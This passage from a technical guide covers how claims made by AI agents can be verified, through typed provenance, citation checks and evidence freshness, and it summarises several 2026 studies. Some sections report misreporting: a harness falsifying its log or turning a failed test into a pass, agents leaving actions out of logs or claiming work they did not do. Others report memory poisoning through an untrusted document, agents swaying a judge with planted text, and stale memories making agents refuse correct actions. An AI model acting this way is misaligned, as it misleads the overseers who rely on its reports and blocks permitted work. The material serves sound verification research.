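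A conclusion shouldn't have a better status than the claims it depends on. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) ranks statuses from refuted through unverified and partial to verified, and gives each intermediate claim the lowest of its own status and its premises' statuses. The comparison of 1,000 with 800 is correct, but claim E stays unverified until somebody verifies both figures. The rule also marks a conclusion as refuted whenever a premise is refuted, which is too strong because the conclusion may still be true. If the inspectors had miscounted and the factory could make only 900 units, claim E would still be true. "Unsupported" would be a better label until a program has redone the comparison.

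In a purchasing system, the status could be "unchecked", "supported" or "unusable", with a reason recorded for "unusable". When the status changes, the program should keep the old version so that people can later see what the agent relied on.

### Typed provenance

The eight fields so far don't show whether a claim is a measurement, a supplier's promise or a model's guess. *Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes giving every stored item a role, which it calls typed provenance. The roles were designed for statements that an agent makes about itself, its user and their dealings with others, but they also suit claims about suppliers.

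| Role | Example from the purchase | What a record can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed event | A counter on the production line logs 52 units | Which device took the reading, and when | Whether the counter works properly |
| Attributed report | The inspectors' signed report | Who made the statement, and when | Whether they were right |
| Derivation | 1,000 units a month is enough for an order of 800 | The inputs and the calculation | Whether it was the right calculation |
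| Hypothesis | "The certificate will probably arrive this month" | That it is a guess | Whether it is true |
| Model prior | "Suppliers this size are usually certified", from the model's training | Which model produced it | Whether there is any evidence for it |

Their full list also has roles for interpretations, beliefs the agent has formally adopted, and retrieved text that nobody has verified. They count model priors, hypotheses, unverified text and probabilistic interpretations as unverified material.

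An item can lead to a new one with a different role, which He and Yu call promotion. For example, an interpretation can come from an attributed report, and a hypothesis from a model prior. The original stays in the store unchanged, and the new item lists everything it depends on. The new item can never be an observed event or an attributed report if anything it depends on is unverified. An agent that guesses the supplier is certified can't turn the guess into an observation by writing it down, summarising it or reading it back later. It has to get the registry's record, which enters the store as a separate item with its own origin.

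As written, the rule covers only an item's direct dependencies. An agent might base a derivation on a hypothesis, and another agent might then present the derivation as a report. The company's policy could forbid that second step, but a safer rule would cover all of the new item's dependencies, direct and indirect.

This system is needed because an agent can easily mistake other properties of a claim for support. Storing a statement shows only that the agent received it. He and Yu describe an agent that reads an untrusted document containing the false statement that its user prefers to share data publicly. The agent's memory program condenses this into the user's profile, and the statement's origin is lost, as with the summaries in the previous section. In a later session, the agent reads the profile entry and tells the user, "You asked me to share this information publicly."

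A valid signature proves who signed a statement and that nobody has changed it since, but the signer may be mistaken or lying. For example, a supplier can sign a false claim about its own certificate. Retrieval proves even less, since a search program returns whatever best matches the query. Five matching notes may all derive from one document, so He and Yu count original sources rather than notes.

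### The 24-case test

To test the rules, He and Yu wrote 24 cases by hand. In 19 of them, an agent was about to make a statement that it should block or qualify, such as one based on an expired permission, an invented memory or a preference the user had since corrected. In the other five, the statement was properly supported and should pass. They ran each case through three sets of rules.

| Rules | Unsafe statements let through unqualified | Supported statements let through |
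|---|---|---|
| Accept anything stored or generated | 19 of 19 | 5 of 5 |
| Check source tags | 18 of 19 | 5 of 5 |
| Check roles, original sources, dates and permissions | 0 of 19 | 5 of 5 |

The typed rules blocked 17 of the unsafe statements. The other two involved current sources that disagreed, and the program reported the disagreement instead of choosing one source. Source tags stopped only one unsafe statement because a tag doesn't show that a permission has expired or that two summaries came from the same conversation.

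This tests the rules, not a working language-model system, as He and Yu make clear. Each case reached the program as structured data with the dates and original sources already filled in, so no model had to read a document, split a paragraph or decide whether a sentence was a report or a guess. The program also left out the checks that confirm where observations and reports came from. A perfect score therefore shows that the program applies its rules correctly when the records are correct. The 18 of 19 result depends heavily on which cases He and Yu chose to write, and five supported statements are too few to show how often the rules would block good claims in practice.

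### Who should write the record

If an agent fills in its own records, it can label a guess as an observation, and the promotion rule won't catch the error. The program that runs the agent, often called the harness, can fill in most of the fields. It fetched the inspection report, so it can record the version, the time and which agent received the file. The model must still propose the claim text and the passage, since that takes reading. A separate checker should assign the role and status.

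That is enough to catch ordinary mistakes, but the harness can also make mistakes or be set up to hide things. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness. They then made one harness falsify its own log in 28 runs. In half of the runs it left out a reply from the model, and in the other half it invented a sentence. Each log entry included a hash of the one before, so that later edits would show up. This hash chain verified in all 28 runs because the log was already false when it was written. Logs can also be wrong by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, lost some of the model's tool requests in 19 of 28 runs when they ran it unmodified.

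Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, prove that better signatures can't reveal what an agent left out of its own log. Suppose a firm states that a person approved every email its agent sent outside the company, and the only record is the agent's log. In one possible history, the agent sent two emails, both with approval. In another, it also sent a third without approval and left it out of the log. The logs are identical, so any rule that reads only the log must give the same verdict on both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so "undecidable" is the only safe answer. Signing the log doesn't help, because the entries are the same in both histories and all of them verify.

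A single violation can still disprove the firm's statement, provided the log of approvals is complete. But to support the statement, an auditor needs a record that would have shown any violation, written by someone other than the agent or the team that runs it. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with an invented case in which the agent's signed log lists three emails and the company's mail gateway lists four. The log passes verification, but it is missing an email sent from the agent's account. The gateway's record doesn't prove that the agent sent that email, since other people could use the account.

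Dai and colleagues tested such a second record. They logged all the harness's traffic with the model from outside the harness, along with the programs it ran and the files it changed, then checked this record and the harness's own log against each other. Using rules fixed in advance, they found 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of 84 unaltered logs as containing anything false. The runs lasted seven minutes at most, so longer jobs may be harder to check. Logging the programs as well as the conversation with the model helped. In 11 runs, the harness changed a failed test result to a pass before the model saw it, so the conversation log contained the false result too, but the program log showed that the test had failed.

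For the purchasing agent, the second writer could be the company's document store, which can log every file it provides. Suppose the agent reports that it found nothing newer than the delivery report of day 10. The agent's own log can't prove this, because the agent may have opened the day 95 report and left it out of the log. The store's log would show whether the agent opened the newer report, but not whether it should have.

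## Checking that the source supports the claim

Once a claim has a record, a checker can open the cited source and compare it with the claim. Claim B in the purchasing example is that the safety certificate is valid, and its source is the page about the supplier's application. The page exists and covers the right subject, so it would probably pass a quick check.

### Four ways a citation can fail

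A citation needs separate checks for whether the source exists, whether it contains the cited passage, whether that passage supports the claim, and whether the agent credits the right source.

| Question | How to check | Result for claim B |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Open it, or compare the stored copy with the recorded hash | Yes |
| Does it contain the cited passage? | Search the text for the passage | Yes, a sentence about an application |
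| Does the passage support the claim? | Ask an entailment model, another language model or a person | No, an application doesn't establish a valid certificate |
| Is it the source the agent credits? | Compare the named source with the one that holds the evidence | Yes if the agent credits the supplier, no if it credits the certification body |

The agent should therefore not use claim B when deciding whether to sign the contract, and should record the reason as "unsupported". The claim may still be true, for instance if the supplier holds a valid certificate and has applied to renew it. The agent can keep the narrower claim that the supplier has applied, which the page does support.

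Even a page with the words "we are certified" would show only that the supplier calls itself certified. For a 400,000-euro contract, the company would probably want confirmation from whoever issues the certificate.

### Earlier research on grounding and citation

Researchers call this grounding, which means tying a model's output to external evidence. In 2023, Rashkin and colleagues set out a standard called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), which measures whether the cited source supports a statement, regardless of whether the source is correct. FActScore, published by Min and colleagues the same year, splits a long text into small claims, called atomic facts, and measures the share that the evidence supports. RARR, by Gao and colleagues, also from 2023, searches for evidence after a model has written a passage, then revises the unsupported claims while keeping the style and structure.

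Newer methods do each of these jobs. AutoAIS automated the judgments that AIS calls for, and most current studies of citations report two related figures. Citation recall is the share of claims needing a citation that are supported by the sources they cite. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their claim. To check atomic facts, developers can use small specialised models such as MiniCheck, which compares a claim with a document. Some systems still use RARR's approach of checking an answer, revising it and checking it again.

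Alvarez, Rajan and colleagues (2026), in *ProvenanceGuard*, point out a gap in many of these methods, which pool all the evidence and accept a claim if any of it offers support. Suppose a medical agent writes, "According to the patient's chart, empagliflozin reduced a mortality endpoint." A patient's chart can't show this, though a clinical trial may well have found it. A checker that pools the chart with the trial report would accept the sentence, and a doctor might mistake a general finding for a fact about the patient.

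### How often agents cite correctly

Some of the sources that agents cite don't exist. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses that ten systems from 2024 and 2025 had cited in answers to research questions. Two of the ten were deep-research agents, which search the web at length and write a long report with citations. Between 5.4% and 18.5% of each system's addresses failed to open. The researchers counted a dead address as invented if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of it. By that measure, the systems had invented 3.0% to 13.3% of their addresses, though some of these may be real pages that the archive missed. The number of addresses tested is unclear, since the abstract gives 53,090 but the counts for the ten systems add up to 23,269.

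A system can produce many good citations and still invent a fair number. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research had the highest rate of invented web addresses, but it had also come first for the number of "effective citations" in *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), the benchmark that supplied the questions, with an average of 111 per report.

Models can correct most dead addresses in their citations if they have a program to check them. Rao and colleagues gave three newer models a tool that tests an address and looks it up in the archive, and let them correct their own citations. The share of confirmed dead addresses fell below 1% for all three, and GPT-5.1's share fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. Another 10% to 20% of addresses remained unclassified, often because the site blocked automated visitors or charged for access. GPT-5 nano, a smaller model, ran the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool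 had flagged.

Getting citations that support the claim is much harder. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports and scored every citation on whether the link opened, whether the page was on topic, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. A language model judged the last two. The table shows results for half of the models.

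| Model | Link opens | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

The page cited for claim B would pass the first two tests and fail the third, like about half of GPT-5.4's citations. A failed citation doesn't necessarily mean the statement was false, because the judge also failed citations when the page didn't mention the fact or the verdict was uncertain. The scoring may also be harsh on some models, because the program applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including any it wasn't meant to cover. The paper mentions 130 questions, but every model's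 success rate is a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests that each model was tested on only about 30. The comparison didn't include newer models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which may do better.

Models cited sources less accurately when they could search more. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of citations whose source supported the claim fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic. The researchers suspect that models mix up facts from different pages as they read more pages, which would explain why the problem appears only in the fact check.

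*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced such errors to the agent that made them in three open-source deep-research systems, each a team of agents that search, take notes and write. Across 20 questions, citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. These figures aren't comparable with those of Onweller and colleagues, because recall also counts claims that need a citation but have none as failures.

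In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports came from the orchestrator, the agent that assembles the report. About 31% of the system's errors were hallucinations. In the rest, the text matched the agent's notes, but either the citations were missing or incomplete, or the notes had no source. MS-Agent sometimes cited the internal number of another agent's note instead of a web page. In TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, 95% of the errors were hallucinations, and the orchestrator often attached an invented statistic to a real source.

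Agents that condensed one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of the sampled items, while AI-Q's search agent got 62.0% of sentences wrong when it summarised several documents together. Hirsch and colleagues therefore gave AI-Q's orchestrator the original snippets instead of other agents' notes. Over 50 questions, citation precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1% and recall from 64.5% to 69.7%, though each recall figure has a standard error of about four percentage points. The result fits the earlier advice to check most carefully where an agent summarises or combines text.

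### How ProvenanceGuard checks an answer

ProvenanceGuard runs after an agent writes an answer and before anyone receives it. Alvarez and colleagues built it for agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools. In their example, an agent cites PubMed, a database of medical literature, as the source for the fact that a fictional patient, Felipe Costa, has active asthma. The fact comes from the patient's history.

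The program first saves the full output of every tool the agent used, along with the tool's name and an identifier for the source. Each output gets its own entry, so here the patient history and the PubMed search are stored separately.

Next it splits the answer into claims, keeping numbers, dates, doses and identifiers exactly as written, and notes any source the answer names. Here the claim is "Felipe Costa has active asthma", and the stated source is PubMed.

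The program then works out which source the claim most likely came from, a step called routing. A small model converts the claim and each chunk of source text into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. For each source s, the program averages the embeddings of its n chunks, e₁ to eₙ, to get r(s) = (e₁ + … + eₙ)/n. It picks the source with the highest cos(q, r(s)), where q is the claim's embedding and the cosine measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. The patient history scores 0.637, much higher than the alternative.

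An entailment model now compares the claim with the most relevant text from that source, reading at most 512 tokens (words or parts of words). The program also checks that every number, date and identifier in the claim appears in the text. Each of these signals can be wrong, so a statistical model trained on 1,597 labelled claims combines them into a probability that the source supports the claim. The claim passes if the probability is at least 0.65. The claim about Felipe Costa's asthma passes easily because the patient history lists the asthma as active.

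After picking a source, the program compares it with the one the answer names. The answer names PubMed, but the evidence is in the patient history, so the claim fails even though it is true. If an answer names no source, the program assumes that facts about a particular patient come from the patient's records and general medical facts from the literature.

Finally, the program allows the answer only if every claim has passed. It also blocks the answer if the checker breaks down. A blocked answer goes to a repair step modelled on RARR and then through the same checks again. In the example, the repaired sentence credits the patient history.

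### Results on medical questions

Alvarez and colleagues tested the program on 281 recorded runs of a medical agent that answered clinicians' questions using synthetic or anonymised records and PubMed. They set aside 40 runs, containing 361 claims, for the final test. A small language model proposed labels for the claims, and human experts reviewed all 361.

The program should have blocked 139 of these claims, and it blocked 138 of them. But it also blocked 67 of the 222 supported claims (30%). These counts follow from the published precision and recall. Its F1 score for blocking was 0.802 (95% confidence interval 0.664 to 0.900). MiniCheck scored 0.783 without tracking sources, and the difference could be due to chance.

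The extra signals seem to have helped mainly by reducing the number of good claims blocked. Based on a calculation from the published scores, the entailment model alone would also have caught 138 of the 139 bad claims, but would have blocked 91 good ones. It was poor at identifying why a claim failed, with only 36.3% accuracy on the full set of verdicts, which distinguish a contradicted claim from one that merely lacks evidence. That matters little for a gate that only blocks or allows claims, but an agent needs the reason to decide what to look up next.

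Routing found the right source for 85.8% of the claims that had an identifiable source, but none of those claims had more than two candidate sources. Alvarez and colleagues also ran a harder test in which many candidate sources covered the same topic. The program found the right source only 50.3% of the time, and 39.2% of the time when another patient's chart was among the candidates. A purchasing agent would face the same difficulty when a supplier has two factories, because their certificates may differ only in an address.

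To test attribution directly, Alvarez and colleagues switched the credited source in 50 answers, and the program caught all 50 switches. Each answer had one obvious switch, so the program might miss subtler mistakes. The agent rarely had a chance to confuse charts with literature in the ordinary recorded runs, so those runs don't show how common the mistake is.

The program blocked 173 of the 281 answers, and all 173 passed after repair. But in 144 of them, the repair step had replaced whatever it couldn't verify with a cautious reply that made no claim, so users probably found the repairs less helpful than the totals suggest.

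### Mechanical checks before a model's judgement

ProvenanceGuard has to infer which source a claim came from. This step is unnecessary if the agent must name the exact location, as in the claim records described earlier. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach in Sauron, a program that judges whether an agent has met a list of requirements. A language model called the investigator searches the agent's log and the files or data the agent left behind, then proposes claims about what happened. Sauron checks each claim before using it.

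Every proposed claim comes with a type and a location. The type might be "value in a stored record" or "order of two events", and the location might be a field in a database or an entry in the log. Sauron checks them in a fixed order:

1. It rejects the claim if the location doesn't suit the type. A claim about the order of two events, for example, must point to exactly two events.
2. It fetches the content at that location, and rejects the claim if there is nothing to fetch.
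3. If an ordinary program can test the claim, it does so, for instance by comparing a stored value with the claimed one. A mismatch means rejection. A match is enough only if the claim states exactly what the program tested.
4. Any other claim goes to a separate call to a language model, which sees only the claim and the fetched content. It must decide whether the content fully supports the claim, without added facts, causes or generalisations.

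The investigator gets each rejected claim back with a reason and can revise it. A verdict on a requirement must then rest on claims that passed.

Claim B would get as far as step 4, because the page opens and contains the passage, but no simple comparison can distinguish an application from a certificate. For free text, Sauron's program accepts a match if the expected words appear anywhere in the stored text, so it could accept "not yet certified" as a match for "certified". A match therefore shouldn't settle a claim that goes beyond the words compared.

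The separate call in step 4 is meant to keep the judge from adopting the investigator's reasoning. After twenty steps of building a case for the supplier, an investigator may interpret "has applied" in the supplier's favor, but a judge that sees only the page and the claim should be less likely to do so.

Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 100 recorded runs of a personal assistant, with 2,586 human-graded requirements. Using GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron reached an F1 score of 0.96 for finding unmet requirements, compared with 0.92 for the best rival. In another test, it detected 97% of the failures they planted in recorded runs and raised a false alarm on 2% of the matching clean runs.

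Doing the mechanical checks first contributed little to accuracy. When Sanayei and colleagues sent the exact claims to the language model instead of to the mechanical checks, F1 didn't change and the cost rose by 1%. Exact claims were rare in that test, and the model handled them well. Removing the language model's check lowered F1 by 0.03, and removing Sauron's access to the agent's log lowered it by 0.15. A better reason to do mechanical checks first is that a program comparing two numbers gives the same answer every time and isn't affected by persuasive wording in a document.

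### When agents report on their own work

When an agent says "I have updated the report," that is also a claim, and the agent's own message is poor evidence for it. In an example from Sanayei and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to track February's spending and update a savings report. The assistant replies that it has done so, but the saved report gives $1,147 for Amazon purchases, while the account data the assistant retrieved gives $1,832.48.

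A checker that reads only the agent's reply can't compare its claims with their sources. Autorubric, which is given the user's request and the agent's answer but not the log or the files, scored 0.65 on the test where Sauron scored 0.96. On the planted failures it did worse than guessing, flagging 51% of the faulty runs and 68% of the clean ones.

*PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (Lei and Lei, 2026) examines reports of completed fixes on AITRAP, a platform where AI agents share solutions to problems. A coordinating account announces fixes to the platform's code and marks them "PASS". Lei and Lei found ten announcements that named a specific change in a specific file. For each, they checked whether the file contained both the named safeguard (the identifier) and the place where the code uses it (the call site). Four of the ten announcements failed this check.

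With only ten code fixes, the 95% confidence interval for the pass rate runs from 26% to 88%, so the reports could be wrong occasionally or most of the time. Lei and Lei point out that these were all the code fixes announced on the platform in that period. The count is therefore complete for AITRAP, but it doesn't help predict what other agents do.

The four failures don't show that any repair was missing, either. In two cases, the safeguard was in a different file from the one named. In another, it was in a file with the right name, but in a folder outside the search. In the last, the safeguard was present, and Lei and Lei couldn't reconstruct why their check had failed it. A second check, which required the file's last change to be no earlier than the announcement, is harder to defend because an honest agent makes the repair before announcing it.

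Lei and Lei also run the platform and the account that made the announcements, and they did the checking. They say that language models drive two other accounts but a human author operates this one, so it's unclear how much we can learn about AI agents from the announcements.

It still makes sense for a developer to copy this method. For example, "I fixed the login check in config.py" contains two claims, that a fix exists and that it is in that file, and a program can test both in seconds. Finding the code doesn't prove that it works, so the developer should also run a test that failed before the fix.

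### Where models misjudge support

Entailment models work from short extracts. ProvenanceGuard's model processes at most 512 tokens, so if the supporting sentence lies outside the selected text, it will label a supported claim as unproven. It also performs poorly on tables and database rows, which don't look like the sentences it was trained on. Alvarez and colleagues added a rule that accepts a claim checked against this kind of data if the claim's values and most of its words appear in the record. Of the 205 claims that ProvenanceGuard blocked in the final test, 176 lacked enough support in the chosen source and 29 had been matched to the wrong source.

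A general language model acting as judge can read more, but its verdicts are far from certain. Hirsch and colleagues' judge agreed with human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences. Two people had labelled each sentence, and a third settled their differences. Before that, the two had a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), which Hirsch and colleagues call substantial. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) cites a correlation of 0.62 between human ratings and a model judge's in a similar search setting. Partly for that reason, it used human raters for all but one of its measures.

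Some of the errors are predictable. Sanayei and colleagues cite research showing that judges' verdicts shift with the order and length of the answers, and that models tend to favour text they wrote. They also warn that an agent could leave text in its files to sway the judge. Sauron's judge receives only the beginning and end of fetched content longer than 12,000 characters, so a decisive clause in the middle of a contract could be left out. Pointing to the clause instead of the whole contract avoids this.

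When a program can redo the work behind a claim, it is better to use the program than to ask a model. A program should recompute totals, percentages, date differences and comparisons from the recorded inputs. For claim E, a program already compares the two capacity figures, but a model may still have to confirm that both are monthly and that the supplier runs two shifts.

A direct query is best when the claim is about what a database contains, such as a price, a balance or the status of a permit. For claim B, the company should look up the supplier by registration number in the certification body's register, because names can be ambiguous. The register would give a status and an expiry date, which a program can compare with the dates of the contract. Finding no entry under that number proves that the supplier has no certificate only if the register is complete.

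The claim's record should include the query and its result, since an agent can query the wrong company. Even with a valid entry, somebody has to decide whether the certificate's wording, such as "industrial pressure valves", covers the components in the contract.

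## Checking that the evidence is still current

Claim A, that the supplier delivers 97% of orders on time, would pass every check in the previous section because the day 10 report supports it. But the agent decides on day 100, and by then a newer report gives 88%. To catch this, a checker has to look at the date of the evidence and what has happened since.

### Three kinds of date

The date a fact held is the day or period the evidence describes. The publication date is when the document came out, and the retrieval date is when the agent fetched it. The agent fetched the report behind claim A on day 100, but the report's figure describes deliveries up to day 10.

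A newly retrieved document can contain old facts, and its dates may not show how old they are. A web server may send an outdated file, and a search engine may return a copy it stored weeks ago. Some sites print today's date on every page, or update the "last modified" date after a spelling correction. An article published this morning may quote a figure from last year's annual report. A program that calculates the age of evidence should therefore start from the date when the fact was true, which has its own field in the claim record. If the document doesn't give that date, the program should use the publication date, though this can make the evidence look newer than it is.

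Some documents state how long they apply, such as a certificate with an expiry date or a quote valid for 30 days. Their age matters less, because a three-year-old certificate may have two years left while a quote from last month may have already expired.

The dates also help a program decide which of two records is newer. Suppose one delivery report, published on day 95, covers all of last year, and another, published on day 60, covers the month before. The day 60 report is better evidence of how punctual the supplier is now. If both covered the same period, the day 95 report would probably be a correction, and the program should use it.

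### Three rules for spotting old evidence

A program can set a maximum age for evidence, look for a newer record, or check that the source hasn't changed since the agent read it. These checks can give different results for the same evidence.

| Rule | What the program needs | Result for the day 10 report | What the rule can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum age | The date the fact held, and a limit | Fails if the limit is under 90 days | A change within the limit |
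| Newer record | A way to find the latest record on the same question | Fails, because the day 95 report gives 88% | Records the search doesn't find, and changes nobody wrote down |
| Unchanged source | The version number or hash from when the agent read it | Passes, because nobody edited the file | A replacement published as a separate document |

In the last result, the matching hash proves that the day 10 report has not changed, but the supplier published its new figure in another file. This rule works best for sources that people edit in place, such as price lists, web pages and settings files. Even there it can raise false alarms, since correcting a comma changes the hash.

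An outdated wiki page, like the one in the Amazon incident, can pass two of the three checks. If engineers change a system and nobody updates the page, the page's hash stays the same and there is no newer page to find. A maximum age would flag the page, but it would also flag old pages that are still accurate. The best check is to compare the page with the system it describes, for example by having a program read the current settings.

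### The verdict on claim A

To apply the newer-record rule to claim A, a program searches for delivery reports on the same supplier and finds the one from day 95. It then has to establish that this report measures the same thing as the old one. The new report should cover the same factory over a later period and define "on time" in the same way. A report that allows two days' grace isn't comparable with one that allows none. The new report should also come from a source with at least as much authority as the old one's.

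If the two reports belong to the same series and differ only in the period they cover, the day 10 report is a superseded record, and the day 95 report doesn't support the 97% figure. Claim A is then stale, so the program marks it as unusable for this decision and links it to the day 95 report. The agent can make a new claim, with its own record, that on-time delivery was 88%. That claim counts against signing because the contract requires at least 90%.

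If the new report had given 96%, the figure in claim A would still be out of date, but the supplier would meet the requirement. It therefore helps to word a claim the way the decision will use it, such as "on-time delivery is at least 90%", and keep the figure as evidence. If the two reports had covered the same period and neither had replaced the other, they would conflict and need a different procedure.

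A search can miss a newer version of a document if its index is incomplete or out of date. Ideally, the document store links each record to its replacement, so that a program can look up the current version directly. A publication schedule also helps the agent tell when a newer document should exist. If a supplier reports every quarter and the latest report the agent can find is 90 days old, another one is due.

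### Working out a maximum age

A maximum age for records is useful when a developer can't reliably search for newer ones. To set it, the developer needs to know how often records of that kind change and how much risk the company will accept.

Suppose records change once in 200 days on average, and a change is equally likely at any time, however old the record is. The chance that a record is still current after a days is then exp(−a/200). If the company accepts a 5% chance that the record has changed, a must satisfy

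exp(−a/200) ≥ 0.95, so a ≤ −200 × ln(0.95) ≈ 10.3 days.

The limit is therefore about 10 days, much shorter than the 200-day average interval between changes. For small tolerances, the limit is roughly the tolerance multiplied by the average interval, here 5% of 200 days. After 100 days, the chance of a change is 39%. At this rate, the inspection report behind claim E, which is 10 days old on day 100, would just pass. The report behind claim A would have a 36% chance of being out of date.

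The 5% is the chance that the record has changed, which is higher than the chance that the claim is wrong, since a changed record may still support it. It also covers only one claim. If a decision depends on five claims, each with a 5% risk, and their records change independently, there is about a 23% chance that at least one record has changed. Keeping the risk for the whole decision at 5% would require a limit of about two days for each claim.

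The constant-rate assumption fails when changes follow a schedule. A bus timetable may change only in October, so the formula would reject a timetable that is still correct in July and accept last week's outdated one the day after the switch. The assumption also fails when changes come in bursts, such as after a merger, or when a developer uses one average for very different records. Prices may change weekly and addresses once in ten years, so a shared limit would be too long for prices and too short for addresses. Changes to different records can also have a common cause. A supplier running out of money may start delivering late and lose capacity in the same month.

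### How claims go stale in software projects

A developer can estimate the rate from past records by counting changes and dividing by the time observed. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, did this for 3,602 context files from 3,346 open-source projects. Context files contain instructions that coding agents load at the start of each session. Many of the claims in them name a folder or file, such as the folder that holds the database code. A program used each project's history to check whether the named folder or file existed when somebody wrote the claim and whether it later disappeared.

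Of 44,732 claims that were correct when written, 1,151 (2.6%) went stale during a median follow-up of 1.7 months, a rate of 0.99 per 100 claims per month. If that rate stayed constant, a claim would stay correct for more than eight years on average, and tolerating a 5% chance that a claim is stale would allow a maximum age of about five months.

The rate was much higher when claims were new, though. Among the claims that went stale on a known date, the median time was 20 days, and 34% went stale within a week. The short follow-up explains some of this, because the study couldn't observe later changes. But the published figures imply that the researchers followed each claim for about 2.6 months on average, so the first week made up at most 9% of the time observed. Ghimire and Damian suggest that developers may still be reorganising the code when they write the file.

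Developers or their agents had corrected or removed 61% of the stale claims by the end of the study, mostly in the same set of changes that moved the code. The remaining 445 had been wrong for a median of 59 days. A claim that isn't corrected immediately tends to stay wrong for a long time.

A freshness check can't find errors in claims that were already wrong when they were written. After reviewing a sample by hand, Ghimire and Damian estimate that 2.2% of path claims were real errors at the end of the study, and that about 56% of those errors had been there from the start. They also examined 184 rules about which parts of the code may use which others, and confirmed that the code already broke 33 of them on the day they were written. One file, for example, forbids a software library that "we are actively removing", although the code still imported it 132 times. Such errors are a reason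 to check a claim against its subject when it first enters the system.

These rates are for paths in open-source code. There is little reason to expect similar rates for prices or delivery figures, so a company would have to measure its own.

### Whether agents check the right memory

An agent may not look for a newer record even when one is easy to reach. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tests this with an agent that inherits six one-line memories from earlier agents at a fictional software company. Each memory links to its source record, but the agent has time to check only two. One memory is a constraint against repeating a discount, because it brought in 31% more new accounts but cut renewals by 12 points.

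On day 76, the agent sees the company's latest figures and chooses two memories to check. On day 79, a competitor cuts its prices again, which makes a discount tempting, and the agent picks one of five actions. In half the episodes, a record from day 68 has withdrawn the constraint. The memory still has the old wording, but an agent that checks it receives both the original record and the newer one. Offering the discount is correct in these episodes because the current record approves it.

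The primary run had 1,800 episodes with six models from Anthropic and OpenAI. When the memory included the constraint, agents checked its source in 20.1% of episodes, below the 33.3% expected from choosing two memories at random. When Nakayashiki replaced the constraint with neutral text, the share rose to 66.9%, so agents were less likely to check a memory that contained an explicit prohibition.

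In the 150 episodes where the newer record had withdrawn the constraint, agents followed the stale memory 77.3% of the time and decided correctly in the other 34. All 32 agents that had checked the source decided correctly, but only 2 of the other 118 did.

Nakayashiki then had the program redirect one of the two checks to the constraint's source, whatever the agent had asked for. Correct decisions rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. When the source confirmed the constraint, redirecting the check made almost no difference. The result held in several further runs.

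| Run | Correct when the agent chose both checks | Correct with one check redirected |
|---|---|---|
| Primary run, six models | 34 of 150 | 145 of 150 |
| New wording | 38 of 150 | 147 of 150 |
| Purchasing scenario | 38 of 150 | 130 of 150 |
| Purchasing scenario, corrected | 36 of 150 | 146 of 150 |
| Ten other models | 92 of 250 | 247 of 250 |

In the purchasing scenario, an old memory rules out a cheap vendor for late deliveries, and two later quarters of data show that its record has improved. The first version mistakenly gave the company three days to replace its supplier when the new vendor needed six weeks to start, so some agents had a good reason to refuse. Nakayashiki corrected the deadline and ran the scenario again.

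In both scenarios, the stale memory made agents too cautious, whereas claim A would make an agent too confident. The closest test of overconfidence is a set of episodes in which the memory left out a constraint that its current source contained. Agents checked the source more often in those episodes, but their decisions still contradicted it in 32 of 150.

Redirecting a check requires knowing in advance which memory matters. In a later experiment, Nakayashiki instead added one sentence to the instructions, telling agents to prefer memories that state a limit on one of the possible actions. Three of the six memories now stated such a limit, and one of those three was stale. Correct decisions rose from 16 of 150 to all 150.

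This rule gets agents to check constraints, but it doesn't indicate which constraint is stale. An agent that followed it by picking two of the three at random would find the stale one two-thirds of the time. With only one check, agents found it in 43.7% of episodes, not much better than the one in three expected by chance, and two of the six models did worse than that. The stale constraint was also the one that limited the tempting action, which probably helped. If the stale memory had been about something else, agents might have used both checks on constraints that were still current.

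Nakayashiki tested a freshness cue by adding the date of the latest source record to every memory, so agents could see that three of the six sources had newer records. The cue did not clearly help. The share of agents that checked the stale constraint fell by 4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from an 11.3-point fall to a 3.3-point rise, so the cue may have been slightly harmful, slightly helpful or had no effect. It showed which sources had changed, but not whether the changes affected the decision.

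Agents reached the constraint's source in 88.7% of episodes when they could make four checks, compared with 17.0% when they could make two in the same experiment. If lookups take little effort, a program should check every memory for a newer record and give the agent the new text. The agent then needs to ration only the checks that take more effort, such as telephone calls and factory visits.

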